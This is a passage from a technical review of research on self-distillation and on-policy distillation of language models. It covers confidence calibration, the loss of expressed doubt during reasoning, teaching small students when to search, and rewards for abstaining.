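If the student names the botanist's birthplace correctly in one of eight attempts, the target is 0.125 even though the teacher has read the answer. The software measures the rate again as the student improves. SDPO already draws several answers per question, so it needs little extra computation. With four attempts or fewer, the targets were too coarse and the students stayed overconfident.

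The table shows each score with the standard method and then with CaOPD.

| Model, task and method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry, SDFT | 49.1 → 50.0 | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.477 → 0.281 | 0.387 → 0.599 |
| Qwen, tools, SDFT | 67.6 → 70.6 | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.320 → 0.242 | 0.085 → 0.555 |
| Olmo, chemistry, SDFT | 45.2 → 44.8 | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.423 → 0.260 | 0.397 → 0.568 |
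| Olmo, tools, SDFT | 67.6 → 72.1 | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.303 → 0.186 | 0.503 → 0.580 |
| Qwen, chemistry, SDPO | 80.6 → 80.3 | 0.157 → 0.141 | 0.177 → 0.134 | 0.571 → 0.669 |
| Qwen, tools, SDPO | 66.2 → 70.9 | 0.298 → 0.133 | 0.303 → 0.164 | 0.504 → 0.573 |
| Olmo, chemistry, SDPO | 63.0 → 64.0 | 0.286 → 0.241 | 0.281 → 0.210 | 0.505 → 0.654 |
| Olmo, tools, SDPO | 68.0 → 67.6 | 0.314 → 0.180 | 0.308 → 0.197 | 0.494 → 0.562 |

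CaOPD improved all three measures of confidence in every row, with almost no loss of accuracy. Two reinforcement-learning methods that penalize miscalibration reached similar calibration errors with Qwen on chemistry, but their accuracy was only 62–66%.

A student that states its own average accuracy as its confidence on every question would get a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Every student trained with the standard methods scored worse than this baseline. With CaOPD, five of the eight students scored better than the baseline, and the other three, all trained with SDFT, scored worse.

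Overconfidence on some answers and underconfidence on others can cancel out, leaving a small overconfidence gap. This must have happened to Qwen on the tool task with CaOPD and SDFT, where its gap was −0.7 points but its ECE was still 0.228.

CaOPD requires a way to check which answers are right. For tasks without a checker, the researchers instead counted how often the student's answers agreed with one written by the privileged teacher. This worked nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.271 compared with 0.266 for Qwen on chemistry.

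### Calibration after training on a second task

SDFT can help a model keep old skills while it learns new ones, but that doesn't guarantee good calibration. *The Illusion of Certainty* trained students on one task, then the other, and tested them on the second. Each cell gives ECE, then strict ranking.

| Test and model | SDFT on the tested task only | SDFT on both tasks in turn | CaOPD on both tasks in turn |
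|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Qwen | 0.321, 0.085 | 0.352, 0.000 | 0.253, 0.510 |
| Tools, Olmo | 0.304, 0.503 | 0.294, 0.349 | 0.285, 0.548 |
| Chemistry, Qwen | 0.486, 0.387 | 0.513, 0.230 | 0.126, 0.662 |
| Chemistry, Olmo | 0.429, 0.397 | 0.500, 0.262 | 0.147, 0.459 |

With SDFT, students that had trained on the other task first had worse ranking in all four rows and worse ECE in three. On the tool task, Olmo's confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right, although its accuracy was slightly higher (69.1% instead of 67.6%), so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the change. Qwen's ranking score was exactly zero, but it was only 0.085 without the earlier training, so the difference was small. The paper calls the problem "calibration forgetting", but these tests covered only the task that the students had learned last.

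CaOPD did better on both measures, but its students' confidence didn't always fit the task they had just learned. After training on chemistry and then on tools, Olmo's stated confidence averaged 43% on tool questions, although it answered 68% of them correctly. Its Brier score was 0.331, worse than SDFT's 0.294.

The researchers describe what the model learns as a "meta-skill" of judging its own reliability, but this skill transferred unevenly to tasks the model hadn't trained on. After training only on tool use, Qwen had an ECE on chemistry of 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 with SDFT. After training only on chemistry with CaOPD, it still stated 95% confidence on tool-use questions but got 65% of them right.

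### Doubt during reasoning

Models also express doubt while they work, for example by writing "wait" before they recheck a step. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied how privileged context affects this habit. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 100 mathematics problems that it could sometimes solve. They varied the contents of its prompt and counted how often its responses used ten doubt markers, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column shows their counts divided by response length.

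| Added to the prompt | Right | Tokens | Doubt markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The solution without the thinking that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Showing the teacher the full solution cut the number of doubt markers by 95%. Much of the drop came from shorter responses, but the rate per token also fell by two thirds.

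Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses, using one set written without help and another written with the full solution in the prompt. Accuracy on AIME'24 went from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, but fell to 20.2% after training on the solution-guided ones. On MATH500, an easier set, the guided responses cut accuracy from 92.2% to 65.5%. Mistakes in the training text can't explain this, because every response was correct. But the unaided responses were about six times as long, so the guided ones may have hurt accuracy because they lacked intermediate work as well as doubt.

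This was off-policy self-distillation, since the solution-guided model wrote the text. Kim and colleagues also ran SDPO, in which the student writes without help. Accuracy on AIME'24 still fell from 54.7% to roughly 32%, a relative drop of about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, to 56.0%. The relative drop was about 46% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 12% for an 8-billion-parameter one, both in their long-reasoning mode. For the DeepSeek model, accuracy dropped less with on-policy training than with off-policy training, but the two runs also differed in their training problems and loss functions, so we can't tell from them how much the student's own text helped.

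One AIME problem asks how many ways there are to fill a two-by-three grid with digits so that the numbers read across the rows add up to 999 and the numbers read down the columns add up to 99. The student trained with GRPO kept rechecking its work and found the right answer, 45. The student trained with SDPO worked out that each column's two digits must add up to 9 and that the top row's digits must add up to 8, but it did not apply the second condition and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

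To test whether losing the doubt markers caused the damage, Kim and colleagues penalized the markers during GRPO, even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is evidence that the words matter, although the penalty also discouraged "check" and "actually" where the model used them for other purposes. Asking the teacher to include more uncertainty raised the number of markers in its responses from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below the 182.5 without a solution, and the student's accuracy still dropped substantially.

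*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo et al., 2026), a companion paper by the same lead authors, reports an experiment that removed expressed doubt without showing the model a solution. The researchers told models to reason without expressing doubt, kept 800 correct responses from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own responses. Accuracy on AIME'24 fell from 50% to 30% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to 43% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Training on responses that omit doubt can therefore lower accuracy even when the teacher hasn't been shown the answer.

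### Why chemistry improved and mathematics got worse

On chemistry, SDPO both shortens responses and raises accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to how varied the questions are. The chemistry collection has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. The mathematics collection has about 14,000 varied problems, and they tested students on competitions outside it. A student that has practiced one kind of calculation hundreds of times loses little by skipping the checks, but it may need them on an unfamiliar problem.

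Chemistry and mathematics differ in other ways too, so Kim and colleagues tested the idea within mathematics by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 problems. With 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly scored well on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO even in training. On AIME'24, the SDPO students trained on the fewest problems did worst, and even those trained on the full collection scored below the starting model.

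This also affects how to read the results on stated confidence, because *The Illusion of Certainty* took its chemistry questions from the same source. The overconfidence gap narrowed there because accuracy rose on familiar types of question. SDPO lowered accuracy in mathematics, so the gap would have widened there if stated confidence had stayed the same, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure stated confidence.

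### Does "wait" measure uncertainty?

Doubt markers tend to appear where a model is unsure of its next token. In the DeepSeek model, the average next-token entropy was 1.34 at the markers and 0.385 overall. SDPO reduced the model's average entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it to 0.401, so SDPO changed more than the model's choice of words. GPT-5.4 counted expressions of uncertainty in the responses, including phrases that the list of markers missed. There were 21 per response before training, 24 after GRPO and 9 after SDPO.

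A doubt can also be useful without identifying an error. In their companion paper, Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions partway through and inserted a short doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of the solutions then reached the right answer. When they cut a solution 90% of the way through and continued it without the doubt, it almost never reached the right answer. But they inserted doubts only into solutions that had failed, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same words would disrupt a correct one.

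Most spontaneous doubts are false alarms. Across four reasoning models, an average of 24% of the corrections that began without a visible error came when the reasoning was wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figure was 37%. That model's doubts may still be informative, since its scores on the same four benchmarks imply that it gets only about 13% of the problems wrong, although the two percentages measure slightly different things. The companion paper also cites d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, who found that words such as "wait" correlate only weakly with better performance.

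In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that every kind of privileged context they tested with a small Qwen3 model lowered the probability of doubt markers, both in the setup that improved the student and in the one that harmed it. When they removed the training loss at those words, the student used them about as often as before and became no more accurate. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) suggests a broader cause, that privileged feedback suppresses the points where a model could switch to a different approach.

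Doubt in mathematics also differs from doubt about a fact. A student that writes "wait" during a calculation can redo it and find the mistake, but after naming the wrong birthplace it has nothing to recalculate. Doubt about a fact helps only if it leads the student to lower its confidence, decline to answer or look the answer up, and neither paper by Kim and colleagues measured those responses. A drop in doubt markers is therefore a warning sign about a student's awareness of its limits, but a poor substitute for measuring abstention and calibration.

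### How much the answer key contributes

If the answer key adds little to a student's accuracy, developers could avoid its side effects by leaving it out. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on math with different contexts. As in the original OPSD setup, the student answered directly during training while the teacher used its long-reasoning mode. The researchers tested the student in long-reasoning mode too.

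| What the teacher read besides the problem | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.7 |
| The right answer | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |
| The full reasoning behind the solution | 2.4 |

Over half of the largest gain remained when the teacher was shown no solution. The teacher still had an advantage because its long-reasoning mode is more capable than direct answering. The student therefore probably gained better access to abilities the model already had. Showing the teacher the polished solution added 1.3 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several contexts. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full reasoning added 2 points early in training. When the students wrote long reasoning during training instead of direct answers, scores fell in both models.

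Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about SDPO and OPSD in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, which covers programming, science, tool use and mathematics. They found that the reported gains did not consistently extend to new problems and came largely from overfitting or from transferring existing reasoning habits.

The solution may also be less useful to larger models. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared continuations preferred by the student with those preferred by the privileged teacher at about 150 points where an attempt had gone wrong. The teacher's choices raised the success rate from 57% to 63% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They made almost no difference at 4 billion parameters (74% in both cases), and at 8 billion the rate fell from 81% to 79%.

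Researchers have also tried to remove the side effects while still showing the teacher the solution. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, found that OPSD students justified steps by citing a reference that wasn't in their prompt, and that their teachers discouraged them from reconsidering uncertain steps. They adjusted the teacher's hidden states to make it mention the reference less and reconsider more. The resulting students were more accurate on competition mathematics than ordinary OPSD students, and they cited a reference and reconsidered steps as often as the original model did. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports that pushing a student away from a teacher that had read the correct solution could make a model that was answering directly reason at length.

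### A larger teacher without the answer key

An ordinary larger teacher discourages hesitation in much the same way on questions it can answer correctly. It can answer only some of them, so the optimism described by the third proposition should be smaller. For a student that is right 50% of the time, the confidence that suits a teacher with the answer key is nearly 50 points too high, while the confidence that suits a larger teacher that is right 80% of the time is 30 points too high.

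The loss of doubt during reasoning is less likely to carry over to distillation from a larger teacher that isn't shown the solution. That teacher still has to work through hard problems, so it can give "wait" a high probability where checking is useful, and it can pass this habit on to some students. In their companion paper, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 800 solutions from stronger reasoning models, in which "wait" appeared 77 times per response on average. Some models then scored up to 2.6 times as high on AIME'24 as before. Others got much worse, and these had given the doubt markers very low probabilities before training.

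CaOPD's confidence target depends only on how often the student is right, so it should also work with a larger teacher, though the researchers tested it only with self-distillation. For the botanist question, the target would average 10% with any teacher. But the student would still name a town, because CaOPD changes the confidence attached to an answer and doesn't teach the student to decline or look the answer up.

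## Does the student learn to look things up when it does not know?

A student with a search tool can look up an answer instead of guessing or declining. In the botanist example, answering from memory averages 0.9 points for the teacher and −0.8 for the student. Suppose a search makes either model 90% likely to be right but carries a 0.05-point penalty. Searching then averages 0.75 points for both, so the teacher should answer from memory and the student should look the town up. If the student copies the teacher and skips the search, it has to guess.

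Search is a clear test of whether a student acts on what it knows, because searches are easy to count and a tester can rerun a question without the search to see whether it helped. In a typical search agent, the model writes a query between special markers, and the software runs the query, adds the results to the prefix and lets the model continue.

### Copying an agent that remembers

The standard off-policy method comes from *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025). A 32-billion-parameter teacher solves each question with its tools, and the developers discard attempts that end in a wrong answer. The student then trains on the teacher's thoughts and actions, but not on the text that the tools return. This is meant to teach the student to find facts instead of memorizing them. However, the developers filter only on the final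 answer, so they also keep attempts in which the teacher correctly remembered a fact instead of looking it up.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Search, Do not Guess* to distill Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-1.7B. The questions came from HotpotQA and usually require combining two facts from Wikipedia. The score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

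| Model | Searches per question | HotpotQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 1.72 | 42.3 |
| Student after off-policy distillation | 1.89 | 47.9 |
| Teacher | 3.02 | 60.3 |

The student knew less than the teacher and searched less. Copying can't fully explain why it searched less, because a perfect copy of the teacher would have searched 3.02 times per question. Small models also struggle to write queries in the required format, so some intended searches never happen. In one example, before distillation, the student wrote that it needed to look up the director of the film *The Great Silence*, ran no search, and then gave the wrong director from memory.

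The researchers read 66 cases where the teacher answered correctly and the distilled student answered incorrectly. In 33, the student relied on a false memory or distrusted what it had found, and in 23 it retrieved too little or the wrong material. Sixteen cases had both problems, so 40 of the 66 had at least one.

They also gave Qwen3-1.7B the evidence the teacher had retrieved for 926 questions, and it answered 74.7% correctly. They present this as a rise from 47.9%, but the two figures come from different questions. The teacher had answered all 926 correctly, so they were probably easier. The small model can use good evidence, but better searching alone might not add 27 points. Some of its remaining mistakes may involve facts that the teacher remembered and never looked up, since the evidence wouldn't contain them.

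### How on-policy scores treat a useful search

On-policy distillation would let the teacher score the student's own searches, but a teacher that already knows a fact may give a low score to a search for it. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, using 396 searches that had improved a student's answers. The same 3-billion-parameter model scored each search twice, with and without the relevant fact in its prompt. Adding the fact lowered the scores of 251 searches (63%). A larger teacher that has the fact in its weights may have a similar bias, but the experiment didn't include one.

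Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents*, used a larger teacher, with 8 billion parameters, to score a 2-billion-parameter student's search queries on questions that can include images. They compared each query's score with how much its results raised the teacher's probability for the right answer. The two measures disagreed on 43.7% of queries, compared with about half if they were unrelated. 19.8% of queries returned useful evidence but were penalized.

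The teacher scores a query before the results arrive, so the score reflects only how likely the teacher was to write the same words. In one case, the student searched in Japanese for free admission to the Towada Art Center and found the answer. The teacher gave the query a score of −1.54 and favored a wording that found nothing useful. Adjusting the scores for what each query found raised average accuracy over ordinary on-policy distillation by 3.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter student and 1.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. These results are about which query to send, so they don't show whether ordinary on-policy distillation makes a student search too rarely.

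### Telling the teacher to search every time

One remedy is to make the teacher behave as if it didn't know the facts. Liu, Sun and colleagues told the teacher to act as a "knowledge-free" agent that must look up everything, and discarded attempts containing phrases such as "I remember". For on-policy training, they included the always-search instruction in the prompt both when the student wrote and when the teacher scored its output.

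The off-policy student now made 2.47 searches per question and the on-policy student 2.84. The table gives their scores on seven tests.

| Test | Ordinary off-policy | Always search, off-policy | Always search, on-policy | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.9 | 57.6 | 56.2 | 60.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 44.1 | 58.5 | 62.9 | 69.9 |
| Bamboogle | 53.2 | 70.6 | 61.4 | 73.1 |
| MuSiQue | 25.4 | 29.2 | 28.6 | 32.5 |
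| BrowseComp-Plus | 10.1 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 21.0 |
| Frames | 16.7 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 36.6 |
| LongSeAL | 6.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 13.5 |

Both always-search students beat the ordinary one on every test except BrowseComp-Plus. The on-policy student searched more than the off-policy one but scored lower on six of the seven tests.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of training on the student's own text. The on-policy teacher was instructed to always search, and the researchers didn't run on-policy distillation without that instruction, so it may have caused the extra searches. The amount of data also differed, with 18,000 questions before filtering for off-policy training and 3,000 questions with eight rollouts each for on-policy training.

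The always-search students' scores also fell less when searches failed. When 10% of searches returned nothing useful, the ordinary student lost 12.1 points and the always-search students lost 2.3 and 1.7. But the always-search prompt also instructed the models to trust whatever the search engine returned. That is reasonable for a test built on Wikipedia, but risky on the open web, where a page about the botanist could be wrong.

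### Choosing questions the teacher has to research

Developers can also change the questions instead of the teacher's instructions. In *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) generated questions by starting from an entity, such as a person or place, and following links to related ones. Before adding an entity, they asked the teacher whether the entity was familiar, and added it only if the teacher answered no. The teacher then researched the questions, and the student trained off-policy on the teacher's attempts.

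The experiment used three teachers, each with the same number of training examples in both conditions. Each score is the percentage of correct answers on 130 questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, averaged over three runs.

| Teacher | Student trained without the filter | Student trained with the filter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 33.08 | 41.28 | 8.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.90 | 32.05 | 6.15 |
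| Kimi-K3 | 55.13 | 63.59 | 8.46 |

Each gain is small, 8 to 11 more right answers out of 130, but all three students improved. The number of searches probably doesn't fully explain the gains. With the filter, GLM-5.1 went from 24 turns per question to 32, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash went only from 39.2 to 40.1, and its student still gained six points. A teacher that already has a likely answer may search only to confirm it, and a student can't learn from such an attempt how to find an answer when it has no guess to start from.

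The filter is rough because it relies on the teacher's own report of what it knows. When Kimi-K3 said it didn't know the first entity, it could still answer 57% of the resulting questions without searching, compared with 84% when it said it knew the entity. The filter also assumes that a smaller student will usually need to look up whatever its teacher has to look up, rather than measuring what the student knows.

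### Always searching or learning when to search

A student that always searches wastes time looking up facts it already knows. To test whether small students could skip some searches, Liu, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on each model's hidden states to predict which queries the model could answer from memory. They then made each model answer the queries with the highest confidence scores without searching. The table shows how many points each model lost on HotpotQA.

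| Share of queries answered from memory | Teacher | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 22.0 | 18.0 |

The loss at 5% is very large. The on-policy student averages 2.84 searches per question, so 5% of its queries can affect only about 14% of questions. Its unaided answers must therefore have ruined the results for at least 63% of those questions. The researchers conclude that small models should always search.

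The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Both students had been through training that discouraged them from using their own knowledge, and the table doesn't include an ordinary distilled student. The test also made the student answer a fixed share of queries from memory, however low its confidence. An agent could instead skip a search only when it estimated its chance of being right at above 95%, for example. A student that knew very little would then hardly ever skip a search.

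Sun and colleagues compared the two policies more directly, using self-distillation combined with reinforcement learning. One version gave the teacher the fact the student needed in its prompt, and another told the teacher to look for evidence. Their own method blended the teacher's scores from the two prompts according to the student's estimated chance of recalling the fact. The results are for a 3-billion-parameter student on seven tests, with at most three searches per question.

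| Teacher's scores | Average accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | 41.2% | 1.92 |
| Instruction to look for evidence | 43.3% | 2.97 |
| Blended by the student's chance of recall | 43.9% | 2.22 |

The blend used a quarter fewer searches with no loss of accuracy. It still gave an average of 84% of the weight to looking for evidence, so always searching was a fair approximation for this student, apart from the extra searches.

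Reinforcement learning without a teacher can similarly reduce searching. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a model attempt each question with search switched off, and penalized all searches on questions the model could answer that way. On other questions, it penalized only searches beyond the fewest needed for a right answer. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 for Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards right answers.

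Simpler rewards made the model search too much or too little. When Tang and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, the model was searching on nearly every question within 50 training steps. When they added a fixed penalty for each search, it stopped making searches it needed, and training collapsed at around step 250. The need for searching also changed during training, as the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

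### Learning what you know by working with others

*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) taught a model when to search without labeling any question as known or unknown. Three copies of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, play a game together. One copy receives a question and can ask the other two for help. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of medical research. Each helper can search, give a firm answer or give a hedged one. All three receive the same reward, which is the accuracy of the final answer minus a small penalty for each search.

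The group does best if each helper searches only when its tool is likely to help, and hedges when it is guessing. Suppose one helper is right 90% of the time after searching and the other 30%, either is right 20% of the time when guessing, and each search carries a penalty of 0.05. The only stable outcome is for the first to search and the second to guess and hedge. The copy that asked them can then tell which answer to trust. When the researchers revealed which helper had which tool, this copy no longer needed the hedges, and the helpers' confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy.

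For training, the researchers ran the game 32 times per question and found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward. Using the average made a single lucky guess less likely to affect the choice. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the best attempt that followed that sequence, and repeated the process three times. They then tested the model alone. The table compares the trained model, given the Wikipedia tool, with the original model, which searched almost every time. Accuracy is the overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1.

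| Test | After the game: accuracy | After the game: search rate | Original model: accuracy | Original model: search rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.404 | 21% | 0.407 | 98% |
| PopQA | 0.321 | 48% | 0.338 | nearly 100% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.434 | 36% | 0.521 | 99% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.538 | 18% | 0.423 | 97% |

On Natural Questions, which asks mostly about well-known subjects, the trained model did as well with about a fifth of the searches. On BioASQ, searching every time lowered accuracy because Wikipedia was the wrong source. But on EntityQuestions, which asks about more obscure subjects, as the botanist question does, the trained model searched too rarely and lost almost nine points.

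Always searching is therefore a sensible default for a very small student whose search tool covers the subject. Learning when to search is more worthwhile if the student knows more, searches are more expensive, or the tool often returns irrelevant material. A student that has learned when to search can still fail on obscure facts, where it is most likely to guess wrong.

### Teaching the decision through distillation

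The game had no teacher. Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KbSD*, tried to teach the decision through self-distillation, by telling the teacher how often the student could answer each question without searching and how good the search results were. The teacher's prompt also contained the right answer and recommended one of four behaviors:

| | Search results are good | Search results are poor |
|---|---|---|
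| **Student usually knows the answer** | Combine both | Trust memory |
| **Student usually doesn't know** | Rely on the search | Decline to answer |

Combined with reinforcement learning, this lowered the "unreliability rate" of a 3-billion-parameter model from 64.3% to 47.6%, compared with a similar method that used rewards alone. The measure is 100% minus the accuracy score and the refusal rate, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect 0%. The model still searched unnecessarily at times, once running ten searches for a navy's name that the question already gave.

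An ablation on five of the tests is more relevant to the choice between on-policy and off-policy training. The unreliability rate was 49.1% with forward KL on the teacher's text throughout and 64.3% with reverse KL on the student's text, which was worse than the 61.9% without distillation. Here too, both the source of the text and the divergence changed, so either could be the cause.

A student can also learn how to ask for help through imitation and when to ask through practice. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to ask stronger models questions when its own knowledge ran out. It first learned how to ask by fine-tuning on examples in which one query had turned a failed attempt into a success. It then learned when asking was worthwhile through reinforcement learning with a penalty for each query. The share of hard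 problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21% to 46%. Lee and colleagues also found that smaller models generally gained less than larger ones from the same kind of relevant hint, so a student that searches at the right moment may still fail to use what it finds.

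## How can training be tied to the student's own success rate?

Several of the search methods relied on how often the student could answer a question unaided. Training can use the same measurement to teach a student that has no search tool when to decline to answer.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining scores 0. A student that is right with probability p averages p − c(1 − p) points when it answers. This is above 0 only if

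p > c ÷ (1 + c)

A one-point penalty for a wrong answer therefore makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being correct is above 50%. For a three-point penalty the threshold is 75%, and for a nine-point penalty it is 90%. On the botanist question, the teacher's success rate is above all three thresholds and the student's is below all three.

The p in this formula is the student's own chance of being right, which a teacher's probabilities don't measure.

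### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests set c to 0, which makes the threshold 0, so even a tiny chance of being right justifies a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being correct. It also finds that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric that may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to choose methods that produce guessing.

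The paper proposes stating the penalty in the question, by telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident because a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but its formula gives 3.) A tester can then vary t and check whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises. The paper calls this behavioral calibration. The model doesn't have to state a percentage, but it does have to decide correctly whether to answer at each threshold.

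### Labels made by probing the student

The older way to teach these decisions is to find out what a model knows and then write its training answers to match. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked a model each training question once. It kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. This still trains the model to state facts it doesn't know, though it also trains the model to say it is unsure of them. Later papers mostly test a variant from the appendix that replaces the answer with "I don't know".

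R-Tuning usually improved the ranking of answers by confidence. Average precision is high when a model's most confident answers are right. For a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on MMLU, it was 69% with R-Tuning and 52% with ordinary fine-tuning. But for the 7-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar subjects in another dataset, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher, 78% to 75%.

Lucky guesses make such labels noisy. To reduce this noise, An and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states to separate known from unknown questions. They kept only the quarter of the questions farthest from the dividing line and used the classifier to choose which of these to label "I don't know". On TriviaQA, a score that combines helpfulness and truthfulness rose from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1 with this method for Llama 3 8B, and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3-8B. If a mistake loses one point,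 dropping the borderline questions should do little harm, because answering and declining score about the same when p is near 50%.

Labels based on a student's success rate describe one model at one moment. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have to rebuild them for every model. They didn't test this, but Wee and Baghdadi's experiment supports it, since labels from a 13-billion-parameter model made a 7-billion-parameter one give many more wrong answers.

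The labels also go out of date during training. When Gao and colleagues rewarded Llama-3.1-8B only for right answers, its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. The model had refused only 6% of the questions before this training, so at least 11 points of the gain came from questions it had answered wrongly. Labels made from its earlier answers would have taught it to refuse those questions.

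Distillation also changes the student's success rate. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation raised every student's accuracy on a single attempt, mostly on problems the student could already solve sometimes. The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts changed much less, by about 10 points or less for most students. A label that records whether the student ever solves a problem could therefore stay the same while the student's success rate on that problem crosses the threshold for answering.

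### Rewarding the student's current answers

Reinforcement learning can avoid stored labels. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to c = 1. The model was trained with GRPO, which makes responses more likely when they score above the average for the same question.

If the student declines with probability a, and its attempts are right with probability p, the average reward is

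(1 − a) × (2p − 1)

A refusal scores 0, so it beats this average exactly when p is below 50%. Nobody has to estimate p to apply this threshold. In a group with one right answer, six wrong ones and one refusal, the average is −0.625, so training encourages the refusal, and the right answer even more. With five right answers, two wrong ones and one refusal, the average is +0.375, so training discourages the refusal.

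Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B answering from memory. The "I don't know" labels for R-Tuning came from 256 attempts at each question.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
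| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward of 1 if right, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half but lost about one point of accuracy. Rewarding only right answers gave the highest accuracy but eliminated refusals, because a refusal scored the same as a mistake.

Changing the reward for declining moves the threshold. If declining scores r, answering has the higher expected score only when p exceeds (1 + r) ÷ 2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents in the prompt.

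| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% increased refusals by 9.7 points and reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6. About 63% of the extra refusals therefore replaced right answers, as expected if the student declined questions it could answer between 50% and 75% of the time. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% mostly replaced wrong answers with refusals. The student seems to have learned roughly where each threshold lay, though the match is only approximate because the three models were trained separately.

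The researchers prefer a reward of 0 for refusing because it produces the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score also gives refusals 0 points. If refusals earned half a point in the test, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 compared with 49.2.

They also tried adding a bonus for declining questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This didn't help, which they attribute to the labels becoming outdated as the model changed. The labels may also have been redundant, because a question that a model fails 256 times in a row almost certainly has a success rate below 2%, and the ordinary reward already favors declining it.

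### Rewards that depend on one success

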